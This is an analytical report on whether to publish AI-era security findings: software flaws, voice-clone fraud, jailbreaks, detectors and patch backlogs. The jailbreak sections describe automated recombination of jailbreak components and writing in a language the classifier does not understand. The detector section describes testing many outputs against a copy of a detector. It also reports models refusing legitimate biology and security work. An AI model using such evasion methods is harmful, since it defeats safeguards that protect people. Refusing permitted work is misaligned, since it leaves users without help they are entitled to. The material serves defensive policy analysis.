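An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a group of attackers would do $100 million of harm if they all had a working attack. Defenders will learn of the flaw only if somebody publishes it, and the fix will then protect half of the targets in time.

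| What agents can do | Attackers with a working attack if the flaw stays secret | Attackers with a working attack if it is published | Harm if secret | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0% | 10% | $0 | $5 million |
| Use published flaws | 5% | 80% | $5 million | $40 million |
| Use and find flaws | 70% | 95% | $70 million | $47.5 million |

Publication adds $5 million of harm when agents can do very little and $35 million when they can use published findings. When agents can find most flaws themselves, publication reduces harm by $22.5 million, because secrecy then keeps the attack from few people and denies defenders the fix. But attackers do the most damage in this last case, whether or not anyone publishes, so a drop in the harm publication adds doesn't mean that software is becoming safer.

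Defenders also have agents, which can shift the balance toward either publication or secrecy. If these agents help the remedy reach 95% of targets in time, harm after publication in the second row falls to $4 million, and publishing is slightly better than secrecy. But if they find the flaw without publication and protect half of the targets in the third row, secrecy leads to $35 million of harm, and publishing leads to $12.5 million more. This second case is most realistic for a company that runs its own software. An open-source project cannot easily repair a flaw in secret, because the patch is public and systems like exploit_agent can read it.

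There is some evidence that defenders use agents well. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a *zero-day*, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan. Security researchers who build an exploit within a day of a flaw's disclosure, as they did for PaperCut, can use it to check whether a fix works.

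A maintainer's patch must fix the flaw without breaking the programs that depend on the code, while an attacker's exploit only has to work. Madhavapeddy considers the patch fundamentally more work. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only to the extent that maintainers can check and release the fixes.

Google expects defenders to benefit most in the end. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts that developers will eventually build AI vulnerability searches into how they write software, making new code harder to exploit than ever. But deSouza also warns of a "critical window of risk" before then, during which attackers can use the same abilities against existing software.

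### Evidence that would show which effect is larger

Researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment with current models and several levels of information. One agent would get only the name of the program, another a one-line rumour, another the public notice, and another the patch. The flaws would have to be newer than the models' training data, and the agents should not be able to look up other people's exploits. If the agent with only the name did nearly as well as the agent with the patch, publication would add little to what attackers could find on their own. Researchers should also test open-weight models, because attackers can use them without anyone's permission.

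Such an experiment would still understate the value of a publication to attackers, because real attackers have thousands of programs to choose from. Even if an agent could find the flaw in any of them, an attacker who has read a notice knows which program to search and saves money on fruitless searches.

If AI mainly makes disclosed flaws easier to exploit, most additional attacks should begin after disclosure, whereas more should begin before disclosure if it mainly makes new flaws easier to find. Google's analysis of January to August 2026 favours the first explanation. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws Google tracked in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers rapidly building exploits for high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days.

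One of Google's examples was a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent had found by itself. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. August fits the pattern less well. Markovic reports 22 zero-day exploits that month, against an average of eight a month in 2025.

Data from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026 is more reassuring. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, also reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of disclosure stayed at about 200, while total disclosures rose. Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers had used by the day of disclosure fell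 from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. However, the median time from disclosure to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Garrity concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

VulnCheck's figures end in June, before the cohttp and PaperCut cases and before Google found exploit_agent. They could also mean that attackers adopted the new tools more slowly than researchers did. Together with Google's later data, they suggest that easier use was probably the larger effect for software flaws by autumn 2026, though by how much is unknown. Both companies can count only detected attacks.

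More informative data would record what each attacker started with. Operators could compare requests to their servers before and after a fix became public to see whether probes like those in the cohttp case exceeded the usual background. Investigators who seize an attacker's server could check whether its agents started with a patch, as exploit_agent did, or with a notice or only the name of a program.

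## Whether a remedy exists

Publication helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. If no remedy exists, their benefit in the expected-harm expression is zero, however many of them read the paper.

The expression also holds only if a remedy stops every attack on the targets it covers. Many remedies stop only some attacks, or only raise an alarm.

| Kind of remedy | Example | What attackers can still do |
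|---|---|---|
| Full fix | The NGINX patch | Nothing with this flaw on an updated server |
| Partial fix | A filter on a hosted model | Look for requests that the filter misses |
| Detection only | Software that recognises machine-written articles | Carry on until somebody acts on the alarm |
| No practical remedy | A virus with no vaccine or treatment | Almost everything they could do before |

Whether publishing does more good than harm can depend on how well the fix works. In the earlier example of a flaw in a widely used device, publishing added $18 million of expected harm, and a full fix on 80% of devices averted $21.6 million. If the fix stops only half of the attacks on the devices that have it, it averts $10.8 million, and publishing does more harm than good. If we also count the fix's protection against attackers who learned the method from the publication, publishing breaks even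 when the fix stops about 52% of attacks on those devices.

A remedy may also exist but require giving up too much. Weaknesses are much harder to remove when people depend on whatever causes them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Shevlane and Dafoe quote the researcher's view that no countermeasure was completely effective short of giving up master keys. Building managers would lose something useful, and somebody would have to change the locks by hand. The error in NGINX was no use to anyone, so removing it took only the work of fixing it.

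### Weaknesses in social life

The criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice in 2019 exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. The habit is useful because most people can recognise a colleague from a few words on the telephone, and the caller is nearly always who they sound like. If employees stopped trusting voices, every legitimate call would take longer. Telling the public to be more suspicious has a similar drawback. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people who learn to distrust fake text may also stop believing true information.

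This kind of fraud still works. CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) attributes a €95 million loss at the bank Fideuram to a call with a cloned voice. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its account would be more convincing if the bank or the police confirmed it.

The FBI first counted complaints involving AI separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint and about 4% of all losses in the FBI's report. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of this, and mentions calls that use cloned voices to impersonate a relative in distress.

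The total also includes fake profiles, forged documents and videos of public figures. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of it to investment scams, so most of the recorded loss probably came from schemes unlike the 2019 call. The FBI thinks its count may be too low. Victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic would have no reason to mention AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI in fraud is well documented but that systematic data on its extent and severity are limited. The figures show a large problem, but there is no earlier count to show how fast it is growing.

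CaraComp reports that banks are adding call-backs, in-app confirmations, delays and second approvers for large transfers. None of these measures requires anyone to recognise a synthetic voice. In a call-back, the employee hangs up and dials a number the bank already holds, so the fraudster has to control the customer's phone as well as imitate the customer. A delay gives the real customer time to notice, and with a second approver the fraudster has to deceive another person. CaraComp gives no figures for how much fraud these measures prevent.

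Banks cannot simply switch from checking voices to checking another personal trait. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes AI that also imitates faces and behaviour, including a normal typing pace.

One counter-measure with an estimated effect is the FBI's programme to warn people who appear to be victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. HSToday reports that the programme has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced their losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $60,000 each. That estimate depends on how much more the victims would have paid without the warning. Like call-backs and delays, the programme interrupts a fraud before the victim sends more money.

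All these measures work the same way whichever model produced the voice, so a bank can introduce call-backs without reading a paper on speech synthesis. Fraudsters therefore gain a better tool from a better voice-cloning model, while most banks learn very little from it. The defenders who can learn the most are those who build detectors of synthetic speech.

### Weaknesses inside trained models

F5 could repair NGINX by correcting the faulty code, but a trained model has no faulty line to correct. Each of its answers depends on many parameters acting together, and the parameters that help it explain how a vaccine works also help it explain the disease.

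A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The developer can respond by training the model further on examples of the jailbreak, paired with refusals. That takes computing time and may change the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the developer has to test the model again. The model may also learn to refuse those particular examples and still comply when somebody rewords them.

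Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and add a *classifier*, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. A classifier is quicker to change, but it gives attackers another system to deceive. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the main model understands and the classifier does not.

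Variants of known jailbreaks are easy to produce. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group broke known jailbreaks into components and built a tool to recombine them automatically. FAR.AI then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, some of them built from components anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes.

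Making a model more resistant to manipulation can make it less useful. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers with different amounts of emphasis on resisting manipulated images. More emphasis made them better on manipulated images and worse on ordinary ones. But Robey's method beat earlier methods on both measures, so better research can reduce how much usefulness a model loses to a safeguard.

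Harmful and legitimate requests to a language model can look alike. A scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, using a classifier to send them to a less capable model.

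Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. In August 2026 the company reported that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests in its own tests. Patients could now ask about their laboratory results, but Fable 5 still did not answer professional questions in virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic said that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no rate, so it is hard to tell whether the change let more of them through.

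Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy look for related flaws in cohttp, and Anthropic warns even approved users that its cybersecurity safeguards may block work that the company allows. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a fair test also has to count refusals of harmless requests as errors. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones.

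No safeguard is complete, so developers combine several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists training the model to behave well, confining it to an isolated environment, blocking some requests and monitoring what it does. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and block 2% of legitimate ones. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get through all three, but together they block nearly 6% of legitimate ones. An attacker who looks for requests that all three miss will succeed much more often.

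### How well safeguards have held up

Testers have repeatedly defeated safeguards that developers had already strengthened. By the time it published its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026 the institute announced Davies and colleagues' automated method, which worked on the best-defended systems. A few months later the institute's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

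But six hours is long by earlier standards. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

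FAR.AI found a similar spread among models that were available at the same time. In July 2026 it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its tool:

| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 (or $24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who does little more than run the tool. Experienced jailbreakers can do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

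A safeguard that costs $14,000 to break is no obstacle to a state agency, but it will stop most novices until somebody gives them a working jailbreak. Publishing a jailbreak for a well-defended hosted model can lead to a partial remedy, because the provider can then block it for every user. Publication does more harm if the jailbreak also works on models whose providers are slow to respond, or on open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards altogether.

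Progress has also been uneven. The UK AI Security Institute found much less improvement outside biological misuse, and almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, the speaker attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies, for example in classifiers. A weak safeguard may therefore be due more to the developer having invested too little than to a limit on what is possible.

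### Detection as a remedy

Defenders may still be able to recognise an attack that nobody can prevent. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) began a well-known test of this idea in AI with *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model that writes news articles on request, and adapted a version of it to tell Grover's articles from human ones. After training on 5,000 of each, this version was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detectors and 50% for guessing.

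Grover gave itself away through the words it left out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To avoid strange choices, Grover picked only from the likeliest words, which together might make up 96% of the probability. Human writers use words outside that group now and then. If each word in a human text has a 96% chance of falling inside it, the chance that a passage of n words never leaves it is

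0.96ⁿ

For 200 words this is about 0.03%. A detector that can locate the cut-off can therefore identify that the unlikely words are missing. Zellers and colleagues suspected that other models were worse detectors because they ranked the words differently and so located the cut-off less accurately. Removing the cut-off did not hide the articles, because Grover's text then became less like human writing as it went on.

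The detector's advantage depended on its size and its training examples. The largest version of Grover recognised its own articles 92% of the time, but a version with about a twelfth as many parameters recognised them only 71% of the time. With few examples from the attacker's model to train on, accuracy stayed near 50%, though adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised it to about 78%. A defender facing an unknown private model would lack the right examples and couldn't be sure of having the larger model.

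These scores apply to the models of 2019, and we should not expect them to hold for current language models or cloned voices. University of Washington's *Grover* (2019) warned that accuracy might fall in practice. The classifiers around hosted models are better evidence of what detectors can do now, although they detect dangerous requests, not synthetic speech or text. The results for Fable 5 suggest that they can block many of these requests, but only after continual retraining and with many false alarms at first.

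False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of the articles on a platform are machine-written, and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 92% of the time. Out of 10,000 articles, it catches 92 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flags 792 of the others, so only about one flag in ten is correct. This is why Zellers and colleagues wanted people to check the results. Even a correct flag does not prove that an article is false, because machines also write accurate news.

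Detecting cloned voices also raises a privacy problem. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a system that could catch someone imitating a chief executive might have to monitor ordinary telephone calls, use large amounts of computing power and interrupt genuine conversations. A bank can reasonably do this on its own customer line, but a telephone company that did it on every call would be running a surveillance system, and many people might prefer to accept the risk of fraud.

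### When publishing a detector helps attackers

A fraudster who has a copy of the detector can test a recording before using it. Suppose the detector catches 92% of cloned recordings. Without a copy, each attempt has an 8% chance of getting past, and each failure may alert the bank. With a copy, the fraudster can make n versions and use one that passes. If the versions have independent chances, the probability that at least one passes is

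1 − 0.92ⁿ

This is 57% for ten versions and 98% for fifty. Making fifty recordings costs very little.

Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the Grover team tested this kind of filtering on articles, those that remained after the detector had removed the obvious ones were harder to detect. Training the detector on many of the remaining articles restored some protection, but defenders need to obtain those articles first. Filtering may also be less effective for long texts. Zellers and colleagues found that generating many outputs and selecting among them did not work well for long articles, perhaps because a long text gives a detector many chances to notice something.

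Publishing a detector helps attackers most when they can easily make new versions of what it detects and all defenders rely on the same copy. It helps them less if each defender trains a private version on different examples. A defender who publishes the method but keeps the working detector private at least makes attackers guess what it will catch.

Keeping a detector private is not enough if anyone can query it. The red team that The Star visited sent thousands of automated prompts to an AI system until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. An attacker could probe a detector in a similar way if it returned a verdict every time, so its operator needs to limit or notice repeated queries.

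A public detector has advantages for defenders too. In *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023), the students Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues altered news articles to see whether Grover would still classify them correctly, exposing potential weaknesses so that later versions could address them. Attackers can run the same experiment, so this favours defenders only if somebody keeps improving the detector. Grover was also both a detector and a generator, so anyone who downloaded it for one purpose could adapt it for the other.

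### "Unpatchable" or "not yet patched"

People who favour publication can object that a weakness often looks permanent only because few people have worked on it. Fable 5's biology classifier improved greatly within weeks, and breaking the best safeguards now takes hours instead of minutes. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. Rowan Zellers argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that research on such defences requires access to the models that make the attacks possible. If so, withholding a result because it has no remedy may prevent researchers from developing one.

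The objection is right about some weaknesses, but attackers can use the result while defenders are still working. Suppose publication would lead to harm of H a year until a remedy arrives after T years. Without publication, attackers who found the result themselves would do less harm, h a year, but the remedy would take longer, S years. Ignoring any harm after the remedy, publishing is better if

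H · T < h · S

Suppose, for illustration, that harm costs $10 million a year after publication (H) and $4 million a year under secrecy (h), and that a remedy would take ten years under secrecy (S). Secrecy then costs $40 million. Publishing costs $30 million if a remedy arrives in three years and $50 million if it takes five, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the wait to less than four years. Researchers who expect others to find a remedy therefore need a rough estimate of how long that will take.

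They should also ask whether those people need a public paper. Only a few companies can change the leading hosted models, so a private report can reach all of them. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report such problems. If so, some publicity may be needed to make companies act, but it can leave out the most dangerous details. FAR.AI published its ranking and prices, which embarrass developers with weak safeguards, but held back some of its attacks. Zellers also wanted the field to discourage the early release of attacks without accompanying defences.

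Although the argument for publicity ought to be stronger when a weakness lies in social practices, since no developer can receive a private report, another paper on voice cloning would be unlikely to make banks add checks much faster. The voice fraud of 2019 was international news, and banks were still adding checks in 2026.

For some weaknesses, more effort may never produce a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine in 2020 despite decades of research. Someone who publishes a way to make a dangerous new virus cannot assume that publishing it will lead to a vaccine in time.

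## How fast and how far defences spread

Even after a fix exists, attackers can keep using a published result against every target the fix has not reached. AI agents can help defenders write a patch sooner, but they cannot make a company install it this week if the company has scheduled the update for next quarter.

Suppose attackers would do $1 million of harm a week if every target were exposed, and protection spreads steadily until it covers everyone after D weeks. On average, half the targets are exposed during that time, so the total harm is D/2 million dollars. A patch that takes nine weeks to reach everyone allows $4.5 million of harm, and a change of habit that takes five years allows $130 million. If one company can fix the problem for everybody at once after a day, the harm is about $140,000.

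### Four ways a remedy can spread

The speed depends mostly on how many people have to act. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Where the weakness is | Who must act | Time needed | What publishing an attack is worth to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider | Days to weeks | Little more than a private report |
| Open weights | Everyone who runs a copy | No limit, since old copies remain | Something to honest users, but it can't disarm attackers |
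| A model inside many companies' products | The developer, then each company | Weeks to months | A lot, if the developer can't reach every company privately |
| Public habits | Millions of people | Years | Little beyond a general warning |

The provider of a hosted model may be able to block a known jailbreak quickly for all users, though Anthropic needed several weeks to rework Fable 5's biology classifier. A provider can start this work from a private report, so publishing the attack before the fix mainly helps attackers. Publishing the attack after the fix can still help other providers whose models have the same weakness.

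Central control spreads mistakes as quickly as it spreads defences. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to Commey, the company's investigators first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The investigators finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

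Old copies of an open-weight model stay in use, but how much that matters depends on the attack. If hidden text in an email can hijack an assistant built on the model, the assistant's owner wants to know about it and will probably install a corrected version or add a filter. If the attack removes the model's safeguards, the people who would need to update are the ones who want the safeguards gone. The hardware needed to run a model can stop some of them for a time. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, although that also excludes many small defenders.

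When a developer corrects a model that other companies have built into their products, each company has to check that the new version works with its product before passing it on. Linux distributors do the same job for ordinary software, and they can be fast. For flaws in the software of the large firms that received Mythos Preview, Mosk found that distributors typically shipped a fix one day after the flaw became public, though about one flaw in six still had no fix after 90 days. Distributors employ security teams to do this, but a shop that added a chatbot to its website may have nobody watching for corrections. A public notice is most useful to companies like that, because the developer may not know they exist.

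Security habits change more slowly still, even when the better habit is well known. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. A public warning may help the people who hear it, but it doesn't need to include technical details of the attack.

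### How long a head start has to be

Defenders who spread a remedy slowly can still come out ahead if they start early enough. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. Suppose defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, so that they take 1/μ years on average. Attackers find a substitute for whatever the laboratory is withholding at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that defenders finish before attackers have a substitute and before the head start ends is

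chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the head start never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within τ years.

If μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With a one-year head start, the chance of success is 0.72 × 0.97, or about 0.70. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, and the chance with the same head start falls to about 0.11. A longer head start would barely raise this chance, which is only one in nine even with unlimited time.

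A longer head start does little in the first case either. A second year raises the chance from 70% to 72%, while doubling defenders' speed raises it to 84%. Cutting the head start to three months lowers it to 42%. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because a set date can pass without anyone being safer.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that neither side's progress affects the other's. It also treats protection as a single event, although some defenders finish long before others. It leaves out leaks and fixes that don't work, both of which occurred in the PHP embargo. Commey chose the rates in the two cases for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

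### When both sides get the same model

Releasing a new AI model to everyone gives defenders no head start but makes them faster. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the added speed is enough, using a game in which a laboratory decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws, each attempting one step a week.

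The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, after which users install it gradually over nine weeks. The AI model that each side uses sets its chance of completing a step in a given week. With Mythos Preview, for example, the chance of finding the flaw is 31% a week, so that step takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

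| Models used | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Claude Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

In the game, a better model helped the defender much more when the attacker did not also have it. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview only reduced the defender's expected loss from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unprotected population, and the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, the loss fell to 9.47 and the attack frequency to 0.26.

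With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender releases a patch before the attacker has an exploit, on average. With Mythos Preview, the order reverses. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete, but their rates suggest it is partly because Mythos Preview improves exploit writing proportionally more than patching. The weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 4% to 26%, and that of writing a patch from 9% to 31%. A new model that mainly improved the writing and testing of patches might help defenders even if everyone had it.

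Landolt and colleagues estimated these rates by giving benchmark results to five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. The game assumes an attacker who cares only about doing damage, a defender who can see how far the attacker has got, and no more than three flaws at a time. In the game, patches spread at the same speed whichever models the two sides use. That speed comes from an industry figure of 63 days for the average repair, which the game uses as the time until everyone is protected. If patches spread steadily, an average of 63 days means full coverage would take about 126 days, so the game probably overstates how quickly defenders patch.

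The most doubtful assumption is that attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. In the calibrated game, the laboratory does best to give defenders a lead of 24 weeks, but this depends on how much the laboratory loses by delaying, a value Landolt and colleagues had to choose themselves. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week lead could therefore end at about the time attackers can use an equally good open-weight model instead.

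Landolt and colleagues varied the chance of success at each step and found that writing and testing patches had the most influence on the defender's losses. Early access therefore helps most where someone is ready to turn findings into tested patches.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried such a head start early in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April, it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

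Mozilla had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing the model, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet released any model of this class to the public. Mozilla's account, cited by Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

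Mozilla was unusually well placed to do this. It controls Firefox's code, and it already had systems for testing the browser automatically, removing duplicate reports, checking patches and building them into a release. Firefox also normally updates itself, so most users didn't have to do anything.

Anthropic also used the model to search other people's open-source software, where repairs have gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals when the company first published them in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

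| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 94% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 88% |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws without a patch fell, but the number without one grew, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

Some of the unpatched reports need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check and warns that they may include false alarms. Others were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But outside security firms had reviewed the remaining 1,862 reports before Anthropic sent them. Even if all 629 patches were for reviewed reports, about two-thirds of the reviewed reports would still have no known patch. Users also may not have installed the patches that maintainers released.

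*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, with 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. Anthropic's total of 629 is the better guide to the number of patches, though outsiders cannot check all of them.

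VulnCheck also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in those two months. It attributes the rise to other people finding flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. Some of the jump may be late record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the list in irregular batches. But if VulnCheck is even partly right, the head start on many of these flaws is already over, at least over other researchers.

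The large firms with early access did better with their own code. According to Mosk, they fixed flaws reported by an outside programme no more slowly than before, despite the extra disclosures. The chance that attackers were already using one of their flaws when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms without access. This is the best evidence so far that a head start can protect people, although it remains unknown when users installed the patches.

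Mosk could study only flaws that firms had disclosed. The programme produced roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms in the study. Anthropic said that its partners, a larger group, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Many of those may still be unpatched, so firms could have kept up with the flaws they disclosed while falling behind on the rest. Anthropic's statement that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average has the same problem, because the average excludes flaws that nobody has patched.

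### Maintainers with more reports than time

Open-source maintainers often cannot check and repair flaws as fast as AI can find them. Pesoli and colleagues divide the work of a repair into finding a possible flaw, checking it, showing how serious it is, preparing a fix, and having someone review and release it. AI has greatly reduced the effort of finding possible flaws, but the later steps still take a maintainer's time.

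Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from an earlier search of Firefox with Opus 4.6, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to examine about five reports for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking would cost between $255 and $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability if each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches with Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings, or at most about $830 per finding. Checking could easily cost more than searching, and in many open-source projects volunteers do the checking.

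Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The new service scans projects that ask for it. VulnCheck argues that this moves the checking to maintainers, and gives the example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of 34 published reports, the curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

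Once a project receives reports of flaws faster than it can handle them, finding more flaws stops making users safer. Suppose a project can handle five reports a week and receives eight. After a year it has a backlog of 156, and a new report will wait about seven months if the maintainers take them in order. Finding the next flaw a month earlier gains nothing unless the maintainers move it up the queue. For this reason, several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

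Repair work was already in short supply before AI. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of flaws reported to them in bulk, including before language models were in use. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw, and their median time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only 28 fixes and may not last.

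AI can take over some of the repair work. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built systems that confirm a flaw by triggering it, then write and test a patch. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a framework for running these systems on real projects. It argues that automation so far has stopped too early, as when Google reported valid flaws in the video software FFmpeg without patches, which the software's maintainers criticised.

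Maintainers still have good reason to check the AI's output. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5.1% of others. A suggested patch can save or waste hours of a maintainer's time, depending on whether it is right or subtly wrong.

Flaws get fixed faster when the people who search for them own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for companies, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report and approve the change. The customers probably also chose the easier fixes first.

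### Organisations that patch late or not at all

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that invest little in security and rely heavily on old software. In the British survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Businesses without such a policy may still update in that time, but even two weeks is slow when attacks can begin within days of a notice.

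Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have gambled on neglecting updates, which used to be sensible. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on targets that promised a good return and left most small firms alone. If an attack on a small firm would bring in $500 on average, it isn't worth $2,000 of a skilled criminal's time, but it is worth $20 of computing. AI can therefore expose firms that have neglected updates for years without suffering for it, and published exploits make those attacks even cheaper.

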